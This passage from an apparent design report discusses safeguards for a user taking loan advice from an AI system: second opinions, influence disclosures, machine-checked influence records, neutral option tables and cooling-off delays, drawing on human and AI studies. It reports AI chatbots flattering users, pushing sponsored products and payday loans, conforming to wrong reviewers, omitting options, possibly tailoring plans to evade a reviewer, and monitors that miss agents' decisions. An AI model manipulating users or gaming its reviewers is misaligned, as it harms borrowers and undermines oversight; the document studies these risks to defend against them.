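It also cannot count on her to know when she needs help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people in longer conversations learned how far to rely on an assistant only if they found out the right answers. On a 20-year loan, Ana would get that feedback too late to use it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisors as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, although their donations did not differ. They also saw advisors who agreed with them as less manipulative, so an assistant that flatters Ana may make her less inclined to check its advice.

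Some people seek a second opinion without being prompted. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal advice, found about 30 posts, or 19.6% of its sample, in which someone asked other users to review an answer from an AI system. But people who never checked the answer would not have written such a post, so the figure does not show how common checking is.

### Advisors who know that someone else will be asked

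In *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) studied how a second opinion affects the first advisor. The first advisor saw a grid of 900 dots, 301 of them filled, and advised a recipient on how many were filled. The recipient saw only nine of the dots and earned a $5 voucher for an estimate within 10 of the right number. The first advisor knew the exact number but had a conflict of interest, earning $5 if the recipient's estimate was up to 99 too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Some recipients also heard from a second advisor, who could study the whole grid without being told the answer and earned money only if the recipient was accurate.

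Among first advisors who knew about the second one, 78.7% overstated the number by 10 or more, compared with 50.5% of those who had no second advisor or didn't know of one. Even so, 48.0% of recipients with two advisors were right, compared with 29.2% of those with only the conflicted one.

The second experiment added a group of recipients who could buy the second opinion for $2. First advisors overstated the number of dots by an average of 112 when they were the only advisor, 173 when the second opinion was optional and 183 when the recipient was certain to get it. Offering the option therefore worsened the first advice about as much as guaranteeing a second opinion. Of the recipients who had the option, 71% bought the second opinion. Those who trusted the first advisor more were less likely to buy it, but the size of the bias in the advice did not affect their decision.

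A third experiment varied the quality and price of the second opinion. An expert second advisor knew the exact number, while a low-quality one saw the grid for only ten seconds.

| Second opinion on offer | First advisors who gave biased advice | Recipients who bought it | Recipients who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 50 cents | 44.6% | 78.6% | 80.4% |
| Expert, $3 | 59.6% | 48.1% | 46.2% |
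| Poor, 50 cents | 66.7% | 52.9% | 15.7% |
| Poor, $3 | 75.0% | 17.9% | 8.9% |

First advisors gave the least biased advice when the second opinion was both expert and cheap. This experiment had no group without a second advisor, but the average overstatement of 70 dots was well below the 112 and 120 dots for lone advisors in the earlier experiments. Recipients in the bottom row did worse than people with a single advisor had done earlier, though the two groups came from different pools. Sah and Loewenstein conclude that the worst arrangement may be an available second opinion that nobody uses.

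In the fourth experiment, no advisor knew the exact number, and some of the 632 first advisors learned that the recipient might return for more rounds or choose someone else. With only one round, a second advisor raised the average overstatement from 46 dots to 70. With the prospect of repeat business, a second advisor made no significant difference (37 dots without one, 31 with one), although the evidence that the two situations differ is only marginal (p = 0.07).

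### Whether an AI advisor would do the same

Sah and Loewenstein explain these results by two opposing forces. A second opinion gives the advisor an excuse to be selfish, because the recipient seems not to trust the advisor and the relationship feels like a market transaction in which each side looks after itself. But a second opinion could also expose bad advice, which would hurt the advisor's pride and drive away future customers. The excuse has more influence when the second opinion is poor or expensive, while the fear of exposure has more influence when it is expert and cheap.

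The evidence for the excuse comes from advisors' own reports. In the second experiment, advisors whose recipients were certain to get a second opinion admitted to pursuing their own payoff more and rated exaggeration as less unethical. But they answered after giving the advice, so they may have been justifying what they had already done. In the fourth experiment, the bias rose but advisors' answers did not change in this way.

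Another explanation is that advisors exaggerated to make up for the weight they expected their advice to lose. The researchers reply that advisors should then have exaggerated most when an expert was cheap to consult, but they exaggerated least. That is only a partial answer, because exaggerating is pointless if an expert will reveal the true number.

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI advisors respond in this way. Training could make a language model give worse advice when there is a reviewer, even if the model has no desire to think of itself as honest. Suppose an advisor gains one point in training for pushing a plan harder, but doing so carries a 20% risk of harm, for which it loses 10 points. Pushing then loses it one point on average. If a reviewer stops 80% of the harmful plans and the advisor isn't penalised for those, the expected penalty falls from 2 points to 0.4, so pushing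 gains it 0.6 points on average. A developer can prevent this by penalising the advisor for harmful plans whether or not the reviewer catches them.

The nearest experiment, reported in Shehata and Li's *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), measured conformity. Three AI models received problems along with the supposed views of other AI reviewers, who backed a wrong answer. With two such reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. Sometimes the models worked out the right answer in their reasoning and then gave the wrong one. These results are a good reason to keep reviewers from seeing one another's opinions, but the experiment gave the models no incentive to bias their advice.

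Some evidence also suggests that explanations of human behavior apply poorly to AI agents. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that how pairs of AI agents assigned responsibility for the results of their joint decisions did not predict whether they compromised, although it does in people.

The original finding applies more directly to the people who build and sell the assistant. If a product team knows that an outside reviewer will check every large loan, it can use that as an excuse to leave a commission-driven default in place. To test the assistant itself, a deployer could give it the same requests under three sets of instructions: one that mentions no reviewer, one that mentions a superficial reviewer, and one that mentions an expert reviewer. The deployer could then count how often the assistant recommends a bad plan or leaves out a cheaper option under each set.

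### Three choices for the designer

The executor should require a second opinion for the few decisions that triage marks as serious. An optional one would miss the people who most need it, because those who trust the advisor are less likely to ask. Offering a second opinion only as an option may also make the first advice worse. For smaller decisions, a request button is better, because a second opinion on everything would lead people to reject too much good advice. The button should be free and take one click, and the second opinion should be good. If hardly anyone uses the button, the deployer should improve or remove it.

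None of these experiments compared reviewing a plan before the user leans towards it with reviewing it afterwards. The case for an early review is that Ana has less to defend before she has told anyone she wants the loan. The executor can start the review when the assistant first drafts a serious plan, and show her both opinions together before anyone asks her to agree. But it would then pay for reviews of plans she would have dropped anyway. If she drops half of them, a £750 human review costs £1,500 for each plan she pursues. A cheaper compromise is to run an AI review at the draft stage and bring in the human adviser only if she is still interested.

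**With or without the first advisor's knowledge.** Keeping the second opinion secret from the first advisor removes the advisor's excuse, but also the fear of exposure. Sah and Loewenstein point out both effects, and add that a confidential second opinion spares people the worry of offending their first advisor. For an AI system, the choice can depend on what the deployer does with the results. If the reviewer is an expert and its findings affect the advisor's training or the operator's contract, the deployer can tell the advisor that reviews take place. If the reviewer is weak or nobody acts on its findings, telling the advisor has no clear benefit and may do harm. Either way, the advisor shouldn't know who will review Ana's plan or what the reviewer looks for, because it could then write the plan to suit the reviewer.

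The operator will know about the review whether or not the assistant does. The risk of exposure and the desire for repeat business can still restrain the operator, for instance if the deployer publishes how often reviewers object to each assistant's plans and lets Ana move her records to a competitor.

### When the two opinions disagree

Ana would naturally paste an objection into her chat and ask the assistant to respond. The assistant would immediately write several paragraphs defending its plan, and the reviewer would not be there to answer. Some of the Reddit users asked two AI models to "argue with each other", but that may favour the more persuasive model, and people are poor at telling true claims from false ones in such exchanges.

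The reviewer's objections shouldn't be accepted automatically either. When Song had AI models check work by a different model, the reviewers correctly identified 771 errors and raised 1,988 false alarms. They rated 55% of the false alarms as major or critical, so a reviewer's severity rating is a poor guide to whether its objection is right.

The executor can instead break the disagreement into parts and send each to whoever can settle it:

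1. **Keep the hold.** Neither opinion releases or cancels the plan.
2. **List the differences.** The executor compares the plan's terms with the reviewer's written view and puts each difference in one line, without either side's arguments.
3. **Check facts at their source.** The executor asks the lender, the employer or whoever else would know. The advisor may submit a document, but it doesn't get to answer the reviewer in front of Ana.
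4. **Send disputed expert judgements to a third person.** This person sees the two positions in random order, without knowing whose they are, and rules only on that point. If the answer is still unclear, Ana hears that experts disagree and what would follow if each were right.
5. **Leave the value choices to Ana.** She sees the remaining options side by side, including keeping things as they are, and decides away from both advisors.

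The assistant recommends that Ana take a 20-year loan secured on her home. The reviewer, who wrote down a view before seeing the plan, would try her existing lenders first, borrow for no more than ten years and use the home as security only as a last resort.

| Difference | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Would her existing lenders give her longer to pay? | Their written reply |
| Could she keep up the payments for six months without work? | Her savings and sick-pay terms, then a second debt adviser if these leave doubt |
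| Is a lower payment worth more years of debt? | Ana |
| Is it worth putting her home at risk? | Ana |

Suppose the existing lenders reply that they would spread the £60,000 over eight years at the same 9%, and her savings would cover six months of any of these payments. She then has four options:

| Option | Monthly payment | Total repaid | Home at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current debts, five years | £1,245 | £75,000 | No |
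| Existing lenders, eight years | £879 | £84,400 | No |
| Secured loan, ten years | £697 | £83,600 | Yes |
| Secured loan, 20 years | £465 | £112,000 | Yes |

Her choice now depends on what she can pay each month rather than on which advisor she believes. The eight-year offer costs about as much in total as the ten-year loan and isn't secured on her home, but she would pay £182 more each month. If she can't pay £879 a month, the ten-year loan may be the sensible choice, and if even £697 is too much, the assistant's plan may be right after all.

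She can show this table to the assistant. If she then chooses one of the four options, the executor can accept her choice, because she has seen what each would cost. If she comes back with a fifth option, such as a larger secured loan that also pays for a new kitchen, the executor should treat it as a new AI-originated plan and send it for review.

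## Disclosing the assistant's own influence

A second opinion on Ana's loan takes time and money, whereas a sentence about the assistant's part in the plan would take very little of either. An *influence disclosure* states what the assistant contributed to the decision, such as whether it first raised the plan and which options it left out. People also use "disclosure" for more general statements about the advisor, as this table shows for Ana's loan.

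| Disclosure | What Ana might read |
|---|---|
| Identity | "This assistant is an AI system." |
| Bias or interest | "This assistant tends to favour loans, and its operator earns a commission on them." |
| Origin | "You asked how to lower your monthly costs. The assistant suggested borrowing against your home." |
| Omission | "The assistant did not mention cheaper insurance, your existing lenders or a free debt adviser." |

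Disclosures of identity and bias describe the advisor in general, so the same sentence can be used in every conversation, while disclosures of origin and omission describe what the advisor did in a particular conversation. Most experiments have tested disclosures of identity or bias, with mostly discouraging results.

### Telling people that the advisor is an AI

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable. This is a strong form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree. One of the four groups saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner made no detectable difference to how much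 people trusted the chatbot, how right they thought they were, or whether they meant to repair the relationship.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations about public policy. People's attitudes shifted by about 13 points whether or not a card told them they were talking to an AI. Many participants in both experiments presumably already knew they were talking to an AI.

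Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested labels on advice closer to Ana's. For each of eight money problems, they wrote the same advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum. The 285 participants saw it with a correct label, a wrong label or none. Even without labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of ten measures. Correct labels changed little, but wrong labels had a larger effect. When AI-style advice carried a human source's label, people rated it 0.42 standard deviations higher both for overall quality and for how well it suited the person's situation.

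The participants rated advice to fictional people and had no money at stake. Still, the results suggest that disclosing who gave the advice is most useful for preventing false attribution. An assistant that attributed its plan to "our lending specialist" could gain some undeserved credit.

The law also focuses on telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users learn this no later than first contact, unless it is obvious. This duty already applies. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and they fit a lender's credit-scoring system better than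 an assistant that advises borrowers. Neither article requires an assistant to disclose that it was the first to suggest a plan or that it left out alternatives.

### Warning people that the advice is biased

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write about public issues, some with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Only the second of the two experiments, with 1,097 people, tested warnings (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The researchers recorded participants' attitudes weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some participants learned of the tool's bias just before writing and others just afterwards. Their attitudes moved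 towards the tool's position, and neither warning reduced the shift.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestions. Ibrahim and colleagues kept their banners on screen for the whole conversation. Besides the plain AI label, they tested a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a longer version which added that this harms relationships and well-being. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right or whether they meant to make amends.

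These results don't rule out a small benefit. The team decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and the confidence intervals for the two stronger banners include a drop of up to about 0.2 in how much people thought they were in the right. All four groups also used the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of the chatbot's influence a banner removed.

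Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did include neutral comparisons. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue. They randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw. When a search page put the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%.

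Another group used the same promotional chatbot but was warned that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no warning or labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, the true difference could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the warning and labels may have helped somewhat. The two groups also took part in separate studies, in January and February 2026, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even a 12-point fall would leave the promotional chatbot much more persuasive than the neutral one.

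*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* provides the main evidence on the other side. Another group in that experiment saw the same card with extra information about the chatbot's persuasive intent and practices. Their attitudes shifted by 6.3 points instead of about 13. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 policy issues, and it was not due to people leaving the conversation early.

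It is unclear why this warning worked when the others didn't. Perhaps people resist more when they are told that a chatbot is trying to change their minds than when they are told that it tends to agree with them, which sounds harmless. But Salvi and colleagues also told people that their chatbot would promote products. The subject may matter too, since many people have arguments ready about public policy but none about a book they have never heard of.

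An operator that instructs its assistant to sell loans could truthfully disclose that intent to Ana, but if the assistant favours the loan because of a habit it acquired in training, there may be no intent to disclose. The warning also left about half of the shift in place. A smaller shift does not necessarily mean better judgement, because a warning could make people resist a chatbot's sound arguments as well as its weak ones.

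### How disclosure changes the advisor

In some studies, people were worse off when their human advisors disclosed a financial interest in the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisors, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisors had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The guessers earned less than when the conflict stayed hidden, and the advisors earned more. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found the same pattern when people guessed the prices of houses in Pittsburgh.

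Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two explanations. Advisors may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. For advice about a number, the result depends on a simple sum:

recipient's error = advisor's overstatement − recipient's discount

Disclosure helps on average only if it increases recipients' discounting of the advice by more than it increases advisors' overstatement. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, measured both with a version of the dot-counting task described earlier, where advisors profit from overestimates. Without disclosure, advisors overstated the number by 29 dots on average, and recipients guessed 15 dots below the advice. With disclosure, the overstatement rose to 92 dots. Recipients said they trusted the advice less, but their guesses were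 on average 9 dots above it. Individual guesses varied widely, so the 9-dot average is imprecise, but there is no sign of a larger discount.

In a second experiment, advisors could refuse the conflicted pay and instead earn money only if the recipient was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, but only 33% did when they knew they would have to disclose it.

| | Average overstatement | Recipients who were right |
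|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable conflict, hidden | 29 dots | 27.5% |
| Unavoidable conflict, disclosed | 92 dots | 13.0% |
| Avoidable conflict, no disclosure | 62 dots | 14% |
| Avoidable conflict, disclosure required | 8 dots | 35% |

The fall from 27.5% to 13.0% could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the rise from 14% to 35% is clearer. A third experiment repeated the effect on advisors, with 39% accepting the conflict when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. Voluntary disclosure may have worked because recipients learned when an advisor had chosen not to disclose.

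Disclosure worked in these experiments because advisors gave up their conflicts of interest. The company behind Ana's assistant could similarly refuse lenders' commissions, and a rule requiring it to publish every commission might lead it to do so, even if no customer read the list. But the company can't as easily remove a bias that its model absorbed from text in which people judge loans by the monthly payment, so that bias is closer to an unavoidable conflict.

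Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Some of these gave recipients feedback or a way to punish bad advice, while others invoked the medical norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker argue that the experiments made it unrealistically clear when an advisor was lying. In medicine, biased doctors often believe their own recommendations, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, report that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients.

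There is a little evidence on whether AI advisors also exaggerate more after disclosure. Salvi and colleagues found that their promotional chatbots used almost identical tactics with and without the "Sponsored" label, except that they sometimes presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality. Ana's assistant could do the same by telling her that the lender "partners with us because of its excellent rates".

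### Why knowing about an influence does not remove it

To correct for an influence, a person needs to know its size and direction. If Ana learns that her assistant tends to favour loans, she still can't tell whether to take a 15-year loan, a ten-year loan or no loan. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people who don't understand how a conflict of interest affects advice may ignore the disclosure. Those who do try to adjust tend to start from the advice and not move far enough, as in the anchoring experiments described earlier.

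By the time a warning arrives, the influence may also have become part of the person's own thinking. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment, the attitudes of people who wrote with a biased tool shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. People may have changed their attitudes to match what they had written, or the tool's arguments may have come to mind more easily. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations. If Ana has spent half an hour explaining to her assistant why a lower payment would help, she may remember those reasons as her own and still trust them after she stops trusting the assistant.

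In a related explanation of their results, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a banner affects how people judge the chatbot, while flattery affects how they see themselves. Participants felt just as understood and validated with the banners as without them. People also tend to think that a general warning applies to others. The banners do affect trust, so an executor that measured only Ana's trust in the assistant would wrongly conclude that the warning had protected her.

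With human advisors, disclosure can even add pressure to comply. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between two dice games, one of them clearly better. Some advisors would win a prize only if the person picked the worse game. When these advisors recommended the worse game, 52% of people agreed if the conflict of interest was not disclosed, and 81% agreed if it was. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable about seeming to call the advisor corrupt or refusing to help. Everyone who got good advice from an unconflicted advisor followed it. If people also followed all good advice after a disclosure, the consent ratio would fall from about 1.9 to 1.2.

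Ana may not mind insulting a computer program, so this pressure could be much weaker for her. A disclosure could still backfire if it comes from the assistant, since Loewenstein and colleagues note that people sometimes take candour as a sign of honesty. In the dice experiments, people followed bad advice less often when an outside source privately told them about the advisor's conflict of interest, and when they could choose without the advisor watching. So the executor should make the disclosure itself and collect Ana's decision in a channel the assistant can't read.

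Finally, people cannot consider an option they have never heard of. If Ana is suspicious of the loan but knows of no alternative, she can only take it or keep her present payments. In the book experiment, the promotional chatbots hedged about unsponsored books and described them flatly, which a "Sponsored" label on another book would not correct. These two tactics predicted people's choices better than any of the ways the chatbots praised the sponsored books, although the researchers did not vary the tactics experimentally.

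For this reason, the experiments on bias warnings are weak evidence about omission disclosures. An omission disclosure gives Ana new choices, such as asking her existing lenders for more time to pay, and she can consider them without working out how much to distrust the assistant. The disclosure has to name the options, because "other products may be available" would be a general warning.

The effect of an origin disclosure is harder to predict. Ana may read that the assistant suggested the loan, agree that it did, and still want the loan. But the disclosure is about her own conversation, so she can't assume it applies only to other people. None of the AI experiments above tested either kind of disclosure, so a deployer would have to test each against no disclosure before relying on it.

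### An influence record for the executor

Disclosure can also be useful without changing Ana's mind, if the executor receives it and follows a fixed procedure. Software that finds "first raised by: assistant" in a record can hold the application, however Ana feels about the loan. Nobody has to estimate how much influence the assistant had or risk seeming rude.

An *influence record* is a short structured file that accompanies the plan. For Ana's loan, it might contain the following (the messages and dates are invented).

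| Field | Entry | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | "How can I lower my monthly costs?" | The executor, from the copy it stored before the assistant replied |
| Who raised the loan | The assistant, in its second reply. Ana had not mentioned new borrowing. | The executor, from the conversation log |
| Terms the assistant added | Her home as security, and a term of 20 years | The executor, from the log |
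| Figures it showed her | Monthly payments of £1,245 and £465, but not the totals of £75,000 and £112,000 | The executor, from the log |
| Options omitted | Cheaper insurance, longer terms from existing lenders, a free debt adviser | A reviewer who lists options before seeing the plan |
| Changes in what Ana said she wanted | Before the suggestion: "I'd like these debts gone." Afterwards: "Twenty years is fine." | Ana and the reviewer, from dated quotations |
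| Changes to the plan since her yes | The lender's rate rose from 7% to 7.4%. Her declared income has not changed. | The executor, from the lender's offer and the form |
| Commercial interests | The operator declares no commission. | An auditor with access to the operator's contracts |

Each field in the record leads to an action. If the assistant raised the plan or added serious terms, the executor applies the triage rules described earlier. If the record lists omitted options, the executor adds them to the choices Ana sees. If the plan has changed since she approved it, her approval is cancelled. A declared commission rules out any reviewer who would share in it.

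The change in Ana's stated wishes needs more care, because she may have had a good reason to change her mind. The executor should show her both quotations outside the chat and ask which one describes what she wants now. If she chooses the later one after seeing the total cost, it can count as her view.

The record should hold facts and quotations but no explanations, because a field called "reason for recommending the loan" would give the assistant another chance to argue for its plan. Under judge-first order, the reviewer should receive the record only after writing her own view, because it lists omitted options that she should try to find herself.

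### Who can check a record that the assistant writes about itself

Ana's assistant is poorly suited to writing this record. It may be unable to explain why it favoured the loan, and it can't list options it didn't generate. As with triage, it may also choose wording that helps plans pass. For example, the entry "user expressed interest in consolidating debt" could be technically true but omit that the assistant had prompted that interest by asking, "Would one smaller payment help?"

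Ana can't reliably check for the assistant's influence either. She could confirm that a quotation is hers, but she may not notice that a helpful question led her towards borrowing. *When History Overrides Intent* cites user research in which people saw some manipulative chatbot behaviour as ordinary assistance.

The safest approach is to have other software fill in as much of the disclosure as possible from a log that the assistant can't edit. For example, to establish who raised the loan, the software finds the first message that mentions new borrowing and copies it along with the message before it. If Ana mentioned a loan first but only in answer to a leading question, anyone who reads the two messages can see that. This also partly answers Cain and Banker's concern about deniability, because an operator that denies its assistant was biased still can't easily deny that the assistant mentioned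 the loan first.

A separate AI monitor can search the log for less obvious choices, although it will miss some. Sun, Yan and colleagues tested eight models as monitors of programming agents in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026). One test used records of real sessions, cut off just before the user objected to a decision the agent had made by itself. The monitors had to identify that decision and find the evidence for it. When they read the ordinary record, they scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the decision.

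Seven of the eight scored higher, by up to 0.10, when a program first grouped the record into requests, actions and responses, each linked to its original entry. All eight also got better at finding at least some of the right evidence. The program doesn't call a language model, so it can't add its own interpretation. An influence record should similarly link every entry to the message or document behind it, so that a reviewer can check a claim in seconds.

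These scores may not carry over to advice, because finding a changed setting in a programming project differs from noticing a one-sided conversation. The test also used only decisions that users eventually objected to, whereas Ana never objected to the missing total repayment because she didn't know it was missing.

The log alone can't show which options the assistant left out. Someone has to compare it with a list from another source, such as the reviewer's first written view. If she lists insurance, existing lenders and a debt adviser, and the log contains none of them, the executor can record all three as omitted. For smaller decisions, a standard list for each kind of request would take less work. Either list may contain options that don't suit Ana, so "omitted" should mean only that the assistant didn't mention them.

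The deployer can test the whole arrangement by staging conversations in which it knows who raised the plan. Some should include leading questions, a change to the form after approval, or an option that the assistant received in its instructions but never passed on. The share of these that appears in the record measures the record's accuracy better than the assistant's assurance does.

### Changing the form of the advice

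A deployer can also change the advice instead of adding a warning to it. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 language models acting as travel-booking assistants. The models' instructions mentioned a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. Each model saw two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message and counted how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

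| Added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Put every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and do not discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as an independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The table request did best, but it also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction did nearly as well without a table, so most of the improvement may have come from the clear rule for choosing. The experiment measured what models recommend, not what people choose after reading a table.

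There is nevertheless good reason to expect a table to help people. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the promotional chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. A table with fixed columns gives each option the same space and shows a missing figure as an empty cell. A promotional assistant could still choose columns that favor the sponsored option or leave out a row, so the executor should set the columns and fill in the figures from original documents.

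The assistant should also do this by default. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for a table, but someone who trusts the assistant has little reason to ask. In a separate test, they told models to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive short-term loans, and had a user describe being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. They did not try the table request in this test. They argue that someone in financial distress is unlikely to compare offers, and that only safety training of the model would help.

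The rule for choosing still matters, because even with a neutral table, an assistant that picked the lowest monthly payment would recommend the 20-year loan. It is therefore better to present the options without picking a winner, as in the earlier table of Ana's four options.

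## Imposing a delay before execution

A neutral table of options does little to help Ana if the executor submits her application a minute after she says yes. The executor can hold the application to give her time to think, much as consumer law gives buyers time to reconsider a purchase from a door-to-door salesman. How much the delay protects her depends largely on what happens if she does nothing.

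### Three rules and what each asks of Ana

A *right to cancel* lets the plan go ahead at once and gives the user a period to undo it. A *wait* holds the plan for a fixed time, then carries it out unless the user objects. *Reconfirmation* also holds the plan, but the plan lapses unless the user approves it again.

| Rule | If Ana does nothing | What she must do to avoid the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Right to cancel | She has the loan. | Remember the right, use it in time and return £60,000 that has already paid off her old debts |
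| Wait | The executor submits the application when the time is up. | Tell the executor to stop |
| Reconfirmation | The plan lapses. | Nothing |

None of these rules protects Ana if the assistant still influences her as strongly as before, because she won't cancel or object, and she will confirm when asked. If she has begun to have doubts, the first two rules require her to act against her earlier decision, while under reconfirmation she can stop the action by not confirming.

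Suppose that by the end of the delay, half of the users who agreed to a bad plan have doubts, compared with 10% of those who agreed to a good one. Also suppose that when a plan proceeds unless the user cancels it, only one in ten users with doubts cancels. When a plan proceeds only if the user reconfirms it, no user with doubts confirms, and 10% of those without doubts forget to.

| | Good plans that go ahead | Bad plans that go ahead | Consent ratio |
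|---|---|---|---|
| Right to cancel | 99% | 95% | 1.04 |
| Reconfirmation | 81% | 45% | 1.8 |

With these invented figures, reconfirmation stops far more bad plans but also 18 more good ones in every hundred. If people were as likely to doubt good plans as bad ones, the ratio would be 1 under both rules, and reconfirmation would only reduce the number of plans that go ahead.

American lawmakers have considered all three rules. Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) recounts that in 1968 the House of Representatives voted for a wait, under which lenders taking security over a home would have to disclose the terms three days before the deal. The committee that settled the final text replaced the wait with a three-day right to cancel after the deal, without giving a reason. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center proposed a form of reconfirmation, under which a sale away from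 the seller's premises would bind the buyer only if she affirmed it in writing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead let door-to-door buyers cancel until midnight on the third business day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Statutes Allowing Consumers "Cooling Off" Periods to Rescind Contracts*.

### How often buyers cancel

Most of the evidence concerns the right to cancel, which lawyers call a cooling-off period. In 2010 Sovern's assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses, mainly home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. More than a third of those 155 said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did.

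Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right in person. Sellers chose whether to mention it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But one admitted not mentioning it because doing so might prompt people to cancel. An executor should therefore tell Ana directly about any right to cancel, since a line in the loan documents is easy to miss.

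An earlier FTC survey of more than 1,400 consumers found nobody who had used the right. Few had wanted to, since only 28 were less than very satisfied with what they had bought. Most buyers also received their goods after the three days had passed, too late to cancel over a fault. Asked why they had done nothing, 27% of the less satisfied buyers said that acting would do no good, and 27% said that they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson.

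Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a study by an Australian state government, found more use of the right. In a telephone survey of 1,500 people, four in ten had bought something covered by a cooling-off period in the previous two years, and 8% of all respondents had cancelled, so about one buyer in five had used the right at least once. This is a share of buyers over two years, while Sovern's sellers estimated the share of contracts. The most common purchases by far were gas and electricity contracts, which are probably easier to cancel than a kitchen renovation already under way. Even so, a third of buyers hadn't known about the right when they bought.

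Low cancellation rates could mean that the rules work. A seller who expects customers to change their minds has less reason to pressure them, so fewer customers would want to cancel. In Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern accepts that sellers may be offering better deals, but he also thinks the rules may be doing no good. He is more sceptical in his 2014 article, where he argues that cancellations are so rare that they are unlikely to deter unscrupulous sellers. His survey can't show which explanation is right, because the sellers who use the most pressure may have refused to answer.

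*Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) shows how a delay could change a seller's behaviour. In its model, eager customers overestimate how much they will want a product later. If customers must reconfirm a purchase after a delay, a seller who charges a price that only eager people would pay keeps only the customers who are still eager. This gives the seller a reason to lower the price until everyone finds the product worth buying, and few people would then drop out. But the seller doesn't always respond this way, and neither reconfirmation nor a right to return the product is always better for customers.

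The company behind Ana's assistant would respond similarly only if it lost something when a plan lapsed. A deployer can also test the two readings of a low cancellation rate by applying the delay to a random half of new users' accounts, each with its own version of the assistant that learns from the results. If the assistant proposes fewer bad plans to those users than to the others, the low rate is a good sign.

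### Making people opt in

Paul Harrison and Josh Newton, of Deakin University in Australia, tested cooling-off and opt-in rules in an online survey of 759 consumers. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that people with a cooling-off period kept to their choice even when they had a subjectively better alternative. About 30% of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. They may have needed a reminder, or the contact may have pressured them.

 

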